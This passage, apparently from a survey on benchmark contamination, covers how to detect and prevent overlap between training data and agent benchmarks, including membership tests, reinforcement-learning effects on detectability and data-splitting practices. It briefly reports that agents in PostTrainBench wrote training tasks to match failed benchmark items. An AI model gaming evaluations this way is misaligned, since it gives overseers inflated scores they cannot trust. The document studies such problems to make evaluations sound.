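
Suppose that a million training examples include 100 duplicates, and that a check has s = 95% and f = 1%. The table also gives the result of passing the flagged examples to further checks with the same error rates:

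| Checks | Duplicates flagged | Other examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Three | 86 | 1 | 99% |

More than 99 of every 100 examples that an apparently accurate check flags are harmless, because harmless examples far outnumber the others. Combining checks helps, but less than the table suggests, because the calculation assumes that their errors are independent. An example that resembles a test item closely enough to mislead one check will often mislead the next.

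False positives matter less when cleaning a dataset than when auditing one. A developer can delete everything the first check flags and lose only 1% of the data, but an auditor who reported all 10,094 flagged examples as contaminated would overstate the amount of contamination about a hundredfold.

### Two checks of terminal data

Ivison and colleagues compared the task descriptions in seven datasets for coding and terminal agents with Terminal-Bench 2.0 and its easier version. They flagged a training task if it shared at least one 13-gram with either benchmark. Six datasets, including their own, had no matches. In the seventh, TerminalTraj, which has 5,500 tasks, they flagged 0.5% (roughly 27) against Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 0.2% (roughly 11) against the easier version.

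Despite these matches, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on TerminalTraj scored 15.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, down from 20.5% before training and lower than the same model trained on any of 12 other datasets. Ivison and colleagues did not check version 2.1 separately because it is a modification of 2.0, so they could have missed matches with wording that changed between the versions.

Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, ran a more thorough check. They compared 1,535 synthetic terminal tasks with 3,251 test instances from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench and the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench:

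| Part of the check | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Identical texts, or a shared run of 13 or 14 tokens | No matches |
| Near-duplicate search | Jaccard similarity of five-token runs | Highest value 0.006 |
| | Similarity of word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily (TF–IDF) | Highest value 0.083 |
| | Shared runs of eight tokens, counting mathematical symbols | 405 pairs |
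| Judge model | GPT-5.6 Luna read 190 candidate pairs | None contaminated or uncertain |

Of the 405 pairs with shared eight-token runs, 210 involved a set of cipher puzzles, and 83 came from each of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1. Zou and colleagues treated these matches only as a reason to look more closely, since common formulas and interfaces can produce them. The judge was told to count a pair as contaminated if one task kept the other's structure and solution but changed the names. It would therefore have flagged the invented Ben Cole task as a copy of the Ruiz item if it had seen the pair.

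The search passed the judge only 190 of about five million possible pairs, and it selected them by shared words and symbols, without embeddings. A training task that restated a test item in entirely different words would probably never have reached the judge. The result is good evidence against copying and light rewording, but much weaker evidence against semantic duplicates, the kind that standard pipelines mostly missed in Olmo 3's data.

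### What task descriptions leave out

Both groups compared task descriptions. Zou and colleagues deliberately excluded reference answers, private scoring criteria and expected outcomes from their comparison. They also did not compare the 2,852 trajectories their model trained on, in which a teacher could have reproduced a solution it remembered from a different task.

An agent task can share any of these other parts with a test:

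| Shared part | Airline example | A way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The training database contains Ana Ruiz's booking. | Compare files and database records, excluding standard software |
| Tool schemas | `split_booking` has a new name but takes the same arguments and has the same effect. | Compare argument types and effects instead of names |
| Hidden test | The training verifier also requires two bookings with one voucher each. | Compare the conditions that the two verifiers check |
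| Solution steps | Both solutions split a booking and apply two vouchers. | Replace names and values with their types, then compare the sequences of tool calls |

These comparisons also produce false positives. Thousands of legitimate flight changes consist of a search followed by a change, so a shared sequence of calls is suspicious only if it is long or unusual. Shared tools may also be intentional, as in NVIDIA's training for financial work. In that case, the developer should disclose them but need not delete anything.

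Language models can read complete environments at the scale of current datasets. Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol inspect all 14,601 tasks in the original version of their dataset, and it flagged 1,592 (10.9%) as having the answer or the tests in the starting environment. This inspection looked for leaks within each task, but a similar one could compare training environments with test environments to detect overlap with a benchmark.

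### Likelihood and membership tests

Someone without access to the training data can use a membership test, which infers from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text. Most of these tests rely on models assigning higher probability to text they were trained on. The simplest score is the average loss per token. Min-K% averages only the least likely tokens, because unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens to which the model gives very low probability. Zlib divides the loss by the text's compressed size, to avoid mistaking repetitive text for memorised text. LiRA compares the loss with that of a reference model. All of these scores need token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

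Researchers usually measure these tests by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen new text. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

*OLMo-Detect* evaluates 18 membership tests on OLMo 2, whose training data is public. Shi and colleagues matched texts from the training data with unseen texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A classifier that saw only the words could not tell the two sets apart. On these matched texts, the best tests reached an average AUROC of 68%. Zlib, one of the simplest tests, was among the best, scoring 63% on the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and 72% on the largest (32 billion). Curated mathematics such as GSM8K was much easier to detect than other material.

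When the seen and unseen texts also differed in ways other than whether the model had seen them, the AUROC of some tests shifted by up to 42 points. This casts doubt on many earlier results. WikiMIA, for instance, contrasts Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023, so a test can do well on it by recognising when a text was written.

An AUROC of 68% is of little use for judging a single item. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, a test with this AUROC and a 5% false-positive rate catches only about 16% of the training texts.

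Weak signals can still add up over a whole benchmark. Let α be the share of the benchmark that the model has seen, and e the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false-positive rate as

m ≈ (2.49 / (αe))²

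Under the same assumptions about the distributions, an AUROC of 68% corresponds to e ≈ 0.66. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a typical size for agents, the audit would be reliable only if the model had seen at least about 38% of the tasks. This would rise to 53% if the auditor also had to estimate the average score of unseen items from 100 comparable new tasks. These figures are rough guides because Shihab and colleagues found that, when the formula prescribed a small sample, it gave the wrong sample size in all nine of their properly matched experiments. Simulating the actual test beforehand gave safer estimates.

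A report of "no evidence of contamination" therefore means little unless it states the smallest α the audit could have detected. Audits can also report contamination where there is none. Shihab and colleagues cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audit results were correct, partly because differences between the texts caused false positives.

Other methods are designed to test a whole dataset. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes dataset inference, which runs many membership tests on every sample, identifies which are informative for that kind of text, and combines them in a statistical test. The paper also describes CoDeC, which adds other items from the benchmark to the prompt and measures how the model's confidence changes. These examples should help a model less if it has already learned the benchmark. A CoDeC score above 80% is strong evidence of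 contamination, a score below 60% suggests none, and scores in between require comparison with other models.

Oren and colleagues' test uses the order of the examples in the test file. Opoku and Banahene recommend it to auditors who want a positive finding of contamination. A model that was never trained on the file should not systematically assign a higher probability to its published order than to a random one. The auditor compares the model's probability for the published order with its probabilities for many shuffled versions, which gives a valid p-value without a reference model. But the test can't detect synthetic copies that the developer reworded individually and mixed with other data.

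### Completion tests

In a completion test, the model has to supply missing text, so the auditor doesn't need access to probabilities. According to *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026), these tests generally combine a "hook", such as a title that points the model to the source, with an alteration of the text. For the airline item, the auditor could name the benchmark, give the request without its booking number, and see whether the model fills in H3T9.

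The false-positive rate depends on which detail is missing. An arbitrary booking number is nearly impossible to guess, but a model could infer from the rest of the request that the website accepts only one voucher. As with recitation, failure is only weak evidence against contamination, because the model may, for instance, have trained on a version with a different booking number.

### Whether the tests survive reinforcement learning

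Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning makes contamination harder to detect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, with answers from a stronger model, along with ordinary training data. They then applied GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question, using only questions from outside the benchmarks. They tried ten detection methods before and after. The last column below gives the AUROC of the loss test, and the other figures are average benchmark scores, all in per cent:

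| Stage | Clean model | Contaminated model | Lead | Loss test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 38.41 | 47.23 | 8.82 | 75.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.53 | 45.55 | 5.02 | 61.3 |

LiRA's AUROC fell from 89% to 80%. After a longer run of 156 steps, the tests that use no reference model performed close to chance. More fine-tuning on clean data did not have this effect, so additional training alone doesn't explain it.

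Wang and colleagues report that 7.14 points of score inflation remained after reinforcement learning, but that figure compares the contaminated model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning. When both models have reinforcement learning, the contaminated model leads by 5.02 points, so the advantage from contamination shrank and also became harder to see.

The researchers trace the loss of detectability to clipping, which stops an update from using parts of an attempt whose probability has already changed a lot. When they removed clipping from GRPO, the loss test's AUROC stayed at about 73%. They argue that clipping mostly discards unusual correct answers, which are more common on questions the model hasn't seen. The model then becomes more confident in its ordinary answers to those questions, which narrows the confidence gap between seen and unseen questions. Many reinforcement-learning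 methods use clipping, so the effect is probably widespread, although these experiments involved no tools or long tasks.

Detection was harder still when the researchers contaminated models that could already reason at length. After fine-tuning on half the test questions, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 60.1% on average, up from 48.4%. Across four such models, average AUROC ranged from 52% to 66% for LiRA and from 50% to 57% for a verbatim-completion test. The models also became more confident on the unseen half of each benchmark, which resembles shallow generalization, so the unseen half was not a clean comparison. A separate control benchmark might still have revealed the inflated scores.

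*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes Self-Critique, a test for models that were trained on benchmark questions during reinforcement learning. The auditor gets the model's most confident answer, asks for a different solution, and compares the model's uncertainty, token by token, in the two answers. If the patterns are very similar, the model may have settled on one rewarded path during training. For an agent, the same result could come from distribution narrowing, or from a policy that allows only one correct procedure, so the auditor would need comparable tasks that the agent had certainly not practised.

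### Comparing original and rewritten items

Performance-based tests measure the effect of contamination or overfitting by comparing a model's scores on original and rewritten benchmark items. The difference can be misleading if the rewritten items are harder for the model. Opoku and Banahene cite an analysis in which uncontaminated models scored about 21 points higher on original HellaSwag items than on paraphrases for this reason.

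*ConStat* (2024) uses other models to correct for this. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Test a group of reference models on the original benchmark and on a rewritten or similar one.
2. Sort the scores on each benchmark separately and fit a curve that links them. Sorting keeps random errors in individual scores from distorting the curve.
3. Use the curve to predict the suspect model's original score from its score on the other benchmark.
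4. Treat any excess over the prediction as inflation, and repeat the calculation on random resamples, including resamples of the reference models, to get a p-value.

Suppose that reference models scoring 60% on the rewritten items typically score 64% on the originals. If a suspect model scores 60% on the rewritten items but 75% on the originals, ConStat estimates 11 points of inflation. This resembles the Inflation Score, but it doesn't require a version of the suspect model trained without the added data. However, if the reference models were also trained on the benchmark, the curve fitted to their scores will be too high and the estimate too low. ConStat also adds a model that guesses at random, to keep the curve sensible when there are few reference models.

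Tests that compare scores on original and rewritten items cannot detect a gain that carries over to the rewritten items. Much of the gain from leaked questions in Opoku and Banahene's experiment survived paraphrasing, so a paraphrase test would find only about six points of it. For one of the four models, StableLM-2-1.6B, scores on leaked questions rose 18 points in the published wording and 21 in paraphrases, so the test result would have had the wrong sign.

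The result was even more extreme on ARC-Challenge's multiple-choice questions. The researchers leaked questions with their correct answers, then reworded the questions but kept the answer options. Accuracy rose by 49 points on the original questions and 51 on the reworded ones, because the memorised answer was still among the options. When they also reworded the options, 24 points of the gain remained. A rewritten agent task could have the same flaw if it kept the original database and the same final state as the answer.

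Small tests also have little statistical power. Opoku and Banahene audited five open models with 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC, plus newly written control questions, and found no advantage for the published wording. But in simulations, their full rule detected a ten-point advantage in only 5% of audits on GSM8K and 11% on ARC. With 800 questions and 200 control questions, the rates rose to 58% and 87%, but few agent benchmarks have that many tasks.

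Confidence and accuracy can give different results when used to detect contamination. PaCoST, which compares a model's confidence on original and rewritten questions, flagged Phi-3-mini on ARC, although its accuracy was 59.5% on the originals and 59.8% on the rewrites. The model may have recognised the original wording without answering more accurately. The flag may also have been a false alarm, since the result is not statistically significant after correcting for the ten combinations of model and benchmark tested.

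Song and colleagues test for memorisation by damaging the questions. In the baseline, one copy of a model passes each question on as completely as possible to another copy, which answers it. In the test condition, several copies each delete information, reword the question and add irrelevant text, and the answering copy receives all their versions. Song and colleagues argue that an uncontaminated model should not consistently do better with the damaged versions, but several models did. Contamination is only one possible explanation, because several damaged versions may together preserve more of the question than the baseline's single imperfect version, and rewriting a question can partly solve it. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

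These methods fail in different ways, so an audit can combine several of them. Audits of agents can also use modified tasks and searches for hidden test rules, and an auditor who has both the training data and the model's weights can use gradient similarity.

| Method | Access needed | What it finds | What it misses or mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram or substring matching | Training data | Copied passages | Misses rewording, flags stock phrases |
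| Near-duplicate hashing | Training data | Lightly edited documents | Misses rewording and short items in long trajectories |
| Embedding search | Training data | Reworded or translated items | Confuses similar topics with equivalent tasks |
| Judge model | Training data and candidate pairs | Semantic duplicates | Misses pairs that the search didn't select |
| Comparison of environments and solutions | Full training and test tasks | Shared databases, tools, verifiers and steps | Flags routine procedures |
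| Likelihood tests | Token probabilities and comparable unseen items | Signs of exposure across many items | Weak on single items, often weaker after reinforcement learning |
| Completion tests | Model outputs | Memorised details | Misses learning without recitation |
| Self-Critique | Token probabilities | Fixed answers learned in reinforcement learning | May mistake narrowed behaviour for contamination |
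| ConStat and other score comparisons | Scores on two benchmarks, and usually reference models or control items | Gains that don't carry over to the second benchmark | Misses gains that carry over, needs many tasks |

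## Ways to keep training data and benchmarks independent

Searches and audits find overlap only after it has happened, but developers and benchmark makers can also prevent it when they create training data, choose between models, design tests and publish results. Researchers have tested some of these preventive measures, while others are only recommendations. None of them makes training data more realistic or varied. That requires separate changes, such as using real logs and more diverse seeds.

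### Recording origins and splitting by them

A developer can store each synthetic task with its seed, its template, the date and the name of the model that wrote it. Recording these details takes almost no effort at the time, and they are often impossible to reconstruct later. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) describes 62,899 model-written documents for testing library cataloguing. The newest 20,367 each have a saved identifier for the brief they were written from. The older 42,532 don't, so nobody can rule out that versions of the same brief are in both their training and test sets.

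These records matter because developers often hold back some of their synthetic tasks as a test. Suppose a generator has ten templates for airline tasks and writes ten tasks from each. In one template, a customer wants to use several vouchers on one booking, and the solution is always to split the booking. The developer trains on 80 tasks and tests on 20:

| | Random split | Split by template |
|---|---|---|
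| Training set | 80 tasks from all ten templates | All the tasks from eight templates |
| Test set | 20 tasks, about two per template | All the tasks from the other two |
| Voucher tasks | About eight in training, two in the test | All ten on the same side |
| Score of an agent that knows only the solutions to templates it has practised | 100% | 0% |

With the random split, each test task has about seven closely related tasks in the training set. Bommarito measured this leakage in a pilot with 600 briefs, each written up by eight models. Splitting the documents at random put versions of 598 briefs in both the training and test sets, while splitting by brief produced no such overlap. The pilot did not measure how the overlap affects scores.

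Different templates can also come from the same original question. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found this in GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark whose 250 templates, at three difficulty levels, all derive from 100 GSM8K questions. Qiu wanted to use one part of the data to predict how much scores would vary in the rest, and first split the templates within each level. No template was in both parts, but 28 to 37 of the original questions were, because their versions at different levels ended up in different parts. Splitting by original question removed the overlap and hardly changed the main result. Qiu didn't train a model on this data, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model could gain from such a leak.

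Data for coding agents is usually split by repository, but practice varies. *From Codebase to Culprit (C2C)* (2026), which trains a system to locate bugs, puts each issue in either the training set or the test set, but deliberately includes every repository in both. That suits a company that will use the system on the same code, but the score doesn't show how well it would handle an unfamiliar project. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) splits by repository, except for one repository that makes up nearly half the collection and had to go in both sets. Of its 109 held-out code-writing tasks, 47 come from that repository and 62 from repositories the model never trained on.

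*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) measured whether the choice matters. The study trained an agent on 230 issues from SWE-bench Verified, with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. These are its pass@1 scores in per cent:

| Test tasks | Number | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues used in training | 230 | 33.9 | 45.7 | 11.8 |
| New issues, same repositories | 180 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
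| New issues, other repositories | 90 | 28.9 | 40.0 | 11.1 |

In this study, neither sharing a repository nor training on the issue itself gave a visible advantage. One possible reason is that SWE-bench uses popular projects, which were probably already in the base model's training data. With only 90 tasks in the last group, the study could also have missed a difference of several points. Splitting by repository is still a sensible precaution, but this result gives no evidence that it changes scores.

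Tool-use data can be split by tool family or domain. The synthetic tools in *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) differ from those in BFCL in subject and argument structure. However, the reinforcement learning used the same function-calling prompt as the evaluation, so the agent could still learn the format.

Splitting data by origin can leave the test set unrepresentative. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reading the layout of forms, assigns each of its 70 templates to either the training set or the test set. The test set has only 11 templates, and 27% of its forms come from education and student services, compared with 8% in the training set.

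The developer also needs to keep benchmark results away from the generator, which could otherwise write tasks to match the failed items, as agents did in PostTrainBench. The people who run the benchmark can report only the total score, and the developers can look for weaknesses on a separate set of tasks. Anthropic describes a similar separation for its alignment tests. There seems to be no experiment that compares training with and without this separation, so for now it is only a recommendation.

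### Choosing a model on one test and judging it on another

Even total scores give a developer information about a test. In an earlier example, the best of 20 equally good training recipes scored about nine points too high by chance. Recipes usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If their true success rates vary with standard deviation s, and the test's sampling error is σ, the real share of a lead over the average recipe is on average

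R = s² / (s² + σ²)

Suppose that 20 recipes have an average true success rate of 50% and s is three points. The winner can be expected to do as follows:

| Tasks in the test | Sampling error | Winner's score | Winner's true rate | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 60.9% | 52.9% | 8.0 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 57.0% | 54.5% | 2.5 points |

A larger test therefore reduces the inflation and also tends to select a better recipe. A second test removes the inflation if the developer uses it only for the final claim, because its random errors didn't affect the choice of recipe. This follows from ordinary statistics and doesn't need an experiment on agents.

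*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) follows this plan in testing whether AI tutors give in to students' mistakes. The study used 108 families of related questions to adjust the marking criteria and kept 252 other families for the published result. It also kept variants of the same question in the same set.

The second test stays independent only if the developer seldom uses it. If the developer runs it on every new version and changes the recipe whenever the score is disappointing, it becomes another development test. Other parts of the agent can be fitted to the test as well as the model's weights. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists prompt libraries, retrieval systems and repeated development cycles among the places where public test material can end up, so a developer should also settle the harness and prompts before running the final test.

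### Private, refreshed and newly written tests

A fixed public test can become unreliable quickly. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it 18 months later.

One alternative is to keep the test private. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose a system called PeerBench in which the tasks stay secret until a model takes the test in a sealed environment. The organisers would replace some tasks in every round and could publish the retired ones. They would publish a digital fingerprint of each task beforehand, so that outsiders could later check that nobody had altered it. PeerBench has a prototype, but Wohnig and colleagues present it as a proposal and give no evidence that it produces more reliable scores.

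Keeping a benchmark private reduces outside scrutiny. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that it gives the owner sole control over access, tasks and scoring. Outsiders also can't check the tasks for errors like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro. Even then, a model's provider could log the questions and train on them.

Another option is to publish the tasks but replace them regularly. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, built a program that collects bug reports and their fixes from GitHub, installs the software, and checks that the relevant tests fail before the fix and pass after it. Every task has a date, so the leaderboard can flag results that include tasks older than the model. The team tests every model itself, five times each, in the same harness.

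In *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) rely mainly on rewriting. They turn a real code change, a known security flaw or a business scenario into a casual request, such as a product manager asking whether an experiment worked. A web search for the request shouldn't turn up the original discussion.

| | WorkBuddy Bench | SWE-rebench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 260, covering code, web pages, office work and security | 57 software repairs in the February 2026 edition |
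| Protection | Reworded requests and occasional new versions | New tasks with known dates |
| Quality control | The starting files must score at most 0.3 out of 1, and the reference solution 1 (code tasks) | Automatic tests and quality ratings by a model |
| Main weakness | Tests and solutions are public from the start | Scores from different months are hard to compare |

Cai and colleagues argue from WorkBuddy Bench's design that it resists contamination, but they do not measure whether it does. Rewording a task stops an agent from finding it by its text, but training on the original can still help the agent. Cai and colleagues accept that models may already have seen the real code changes behind 34 of the 80 coding tasks.

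Cai and colleagues report that models given these vague requests sometimes write code that behaves correctly but fails because it uses the wrong function name or output format. As in SWE-bench Verified, such failures favour models that remember the solution, and WorkBuddy Bench's solutions are public. Since February 2026, some SWE-rebench tasks have instead given the names of the functions that the tests call.

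Results on SWE-rebench's new tasks provide some evidence that scores on SWE-bench Verified are inflated. DeepSeek-V3's March 2025 version scored 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified but 21.3% on tasks from March and April 2025. The new tasks may be harder or more often faulty, so it is more useful to compare the model with its previous version, from December. The March version scored 4.5 points higher than the December version on SWE-bench Verified and 0.6 points lower on the new tasks. However, it scored 2.6 points higher on tasks from January, so this is weak evidence of inflation.

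Automatic collection makes it practical to replace tasks often, but lowers their quality. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to rate the tasks. It matched human ratings 67% of the time on whether the tests were fair and 79% on whether the bug report was clear. Always giving the more common answer about clarity would have matched 80% of the time.

Replacing benchmark tasks frequently also makes comparisons between models unstable. According to the SWE-rebench site (2026), Kimi K2 Thinking led Kimi K2.5 by 5.9 points in January 2026 and trailed it by 1.1 in February. The cause of the change is unclear, because the February edition used new tasks and also dropped the worked examples from the prompt and the 80-step limit. Chance could also be responsible, since each of the 57 tasks is worth almost two points and the top 20 entries were only 7.3 points apart.

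Old editions remain available for training. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 tasks that anyone can download, and Badertdinov and colleagues released more than 21,000 from the same pipeline for training and testing agents. Dating the tasks doesn't prevent a model trained on them from learning the format and style of next month's test, even if none of that test's items were in its training data.

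Generating variants is a cheaper way to get new tasks. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) creates 30 versions of each of 19 office-task templates by filling in random values and files. Roig argues that memorisation is no longer a concern because no model takes exactly the same test twice. But a model can still learn the solutions to the 19 templates, as the agent did in the airline example. Roig also notes that random values can make some versions of a task much harder than others.

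Variants of a few templates also provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 GSM-Symbolic problems and tested a small mathematics model on them. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time. The effect was much smaller for software repositories. Taking 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

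Models can also write complete new tests after another model's training has ended. Bommarito found that model rankings on such texts carried over to human-written texts more reliably than absolute scores did. In a study that Bommarito cites, model-written versions of two reading tests met the guidelines for human annotators but were easier for models than the originals.

Tasks written from scratch by people, like those in DeepSWE, avoid some of these problems, but they take more work and lose this advantage once developers can train on them. Their difficulty can also become outdated. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) chose questions on which models would score between 46.9% and 74.6% in August 2026. Seven weeks later, only 29 of 108 models were in that range, and the best scored 91.6%.

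### How many datasets it takes to lead a ranking

Many rankings combine results on several datasets. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of those datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place.

If the ranking uses the average score, the best strategy is to train on the datasets with the most room for improvement. Let m be the number of datasets, Δ the model's distance from the leader's average, and G₁ ≥ G₂ ≥ … the largest possible gains in order. The developer needs the smallest k for which

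G₁ + G₂ + … + G_k ≥ m · Δ

For example, a model that averages 70% on ten datasets needs 60 more points in total to match a leader at 76%. If it can gain 35 points on one dataset and 30 on another, training on those two is enough.

Gordienko and colleagues applied such formulas to the published scores of 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. These are the numbers of datasets that the median model would need:

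| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Match or beat each rival on at least half the datasets | 29 | 12 |
| Average share of models matched or beaten | 44.5 | 22 |

The last rule, called mean win rate, is the hardest to manipulate because a very large gain on one dataset counts only by how many other models it moves a model past. But adding or removing models can change the order of the rest. This is partly why HELM, the project behind the MMLU scores, used an average score for its 2025 ranking.

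Gordienko and colleagues calculated these results from real scores and did not train any models to test them. They assume that training on a dataset brings a perfect score on that dataset and has no effect on others. The developer would need more datasets if real gains are smaller, but might need fewer if the gains spread to related datasets. A model that is already strong also needs fewer datasets than the median. When models are ranked by average score, 14% of the MMLU models could reach first place by training on at most five subjects, compared with 5% when they are ranked by mean win rate.

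### What to publish with a score

A control benchmark is one of the better-tested safeguards, because experiments have repeatedly shown gains on a target test that don't carry over to another. Evaluators can also report the Anti-Hack score, which penalises recited items. Giving each model the same practice before comparing them is another tested option.

Testing models in a second harness can also change their ranking. Cai and colleagues tested seven models in two harnesses, CodeBuddy Code and Claude Code. On the security tasks, GPT-5.5 rose from 64.4 in CodeBuddy Code to 77.9 in Claude Code, which moved it from sixth place to second, while MiniMax-M3 fell from 74.1 to 59.3. On office tasks, five of the seven models' scores changed by less than two points. The maintainers of SWE-bench instead use a single versioned harness and don't tune it for higher scores. This makes comparisons fairer,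 but a model may do better or worse in other software.

Anyone publishing a score should also state which tasks it includes. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, GPT-5's published result covers 477 of the 500 tasks and Claude Sonnet 3.7's covers 489. A score of 75% on 477 tasks could mean anything from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends publishing the result for every item, which helps others find questions that are faulty or too easy. Many benchmarks don't publish these results, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places different benchmarks on one scale, had to use average scores.

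Developers are uneven in disclosing overlap between benchmarks and training data. Roig cites an October 2024 analysis in which only nine of 30 prominent models came with information about this overlap. Some recent reports give more detail, with those on Rufus-Air and Jais 3 listing the number of examples removed and NVIDIA describing how it built training data around a financial benchmark. But nearly all the filters that developers describe compare wording, so data described as decontaminated may still contain semantic duplicates.

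*Trajectory2Gym* (2026) is a good example of precise disclosure. It states that its training conversations were built from the same 50 τ-bench airline tasks used for evaluation, and treats the airline result as performance on familiar tasks, not as evidence of generalization. For BFCL, it uses separate examples for training and evaluation but warns that both sets may involve related tool behaviour.

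A useful decontamination report would name the benchmark versions, the search methods and thresholds, and the parts of each task that the developer compared. It would also state how many examples the developer removed and how often they consulted the test. No study appears to have measured whether such reports make published scores more reliable.

Evidence from real use is the least common. Cai and colleagues matched the mix of tasks in WorkBuddy Bench to their company's records of what users ask for, without including any user's request. This makes the tasks' subjects more realistic, but it doesn't show that a higher score means more useful work. A company with such records could test that by comparing models' benchmark scores with how often users keep the agents' work.
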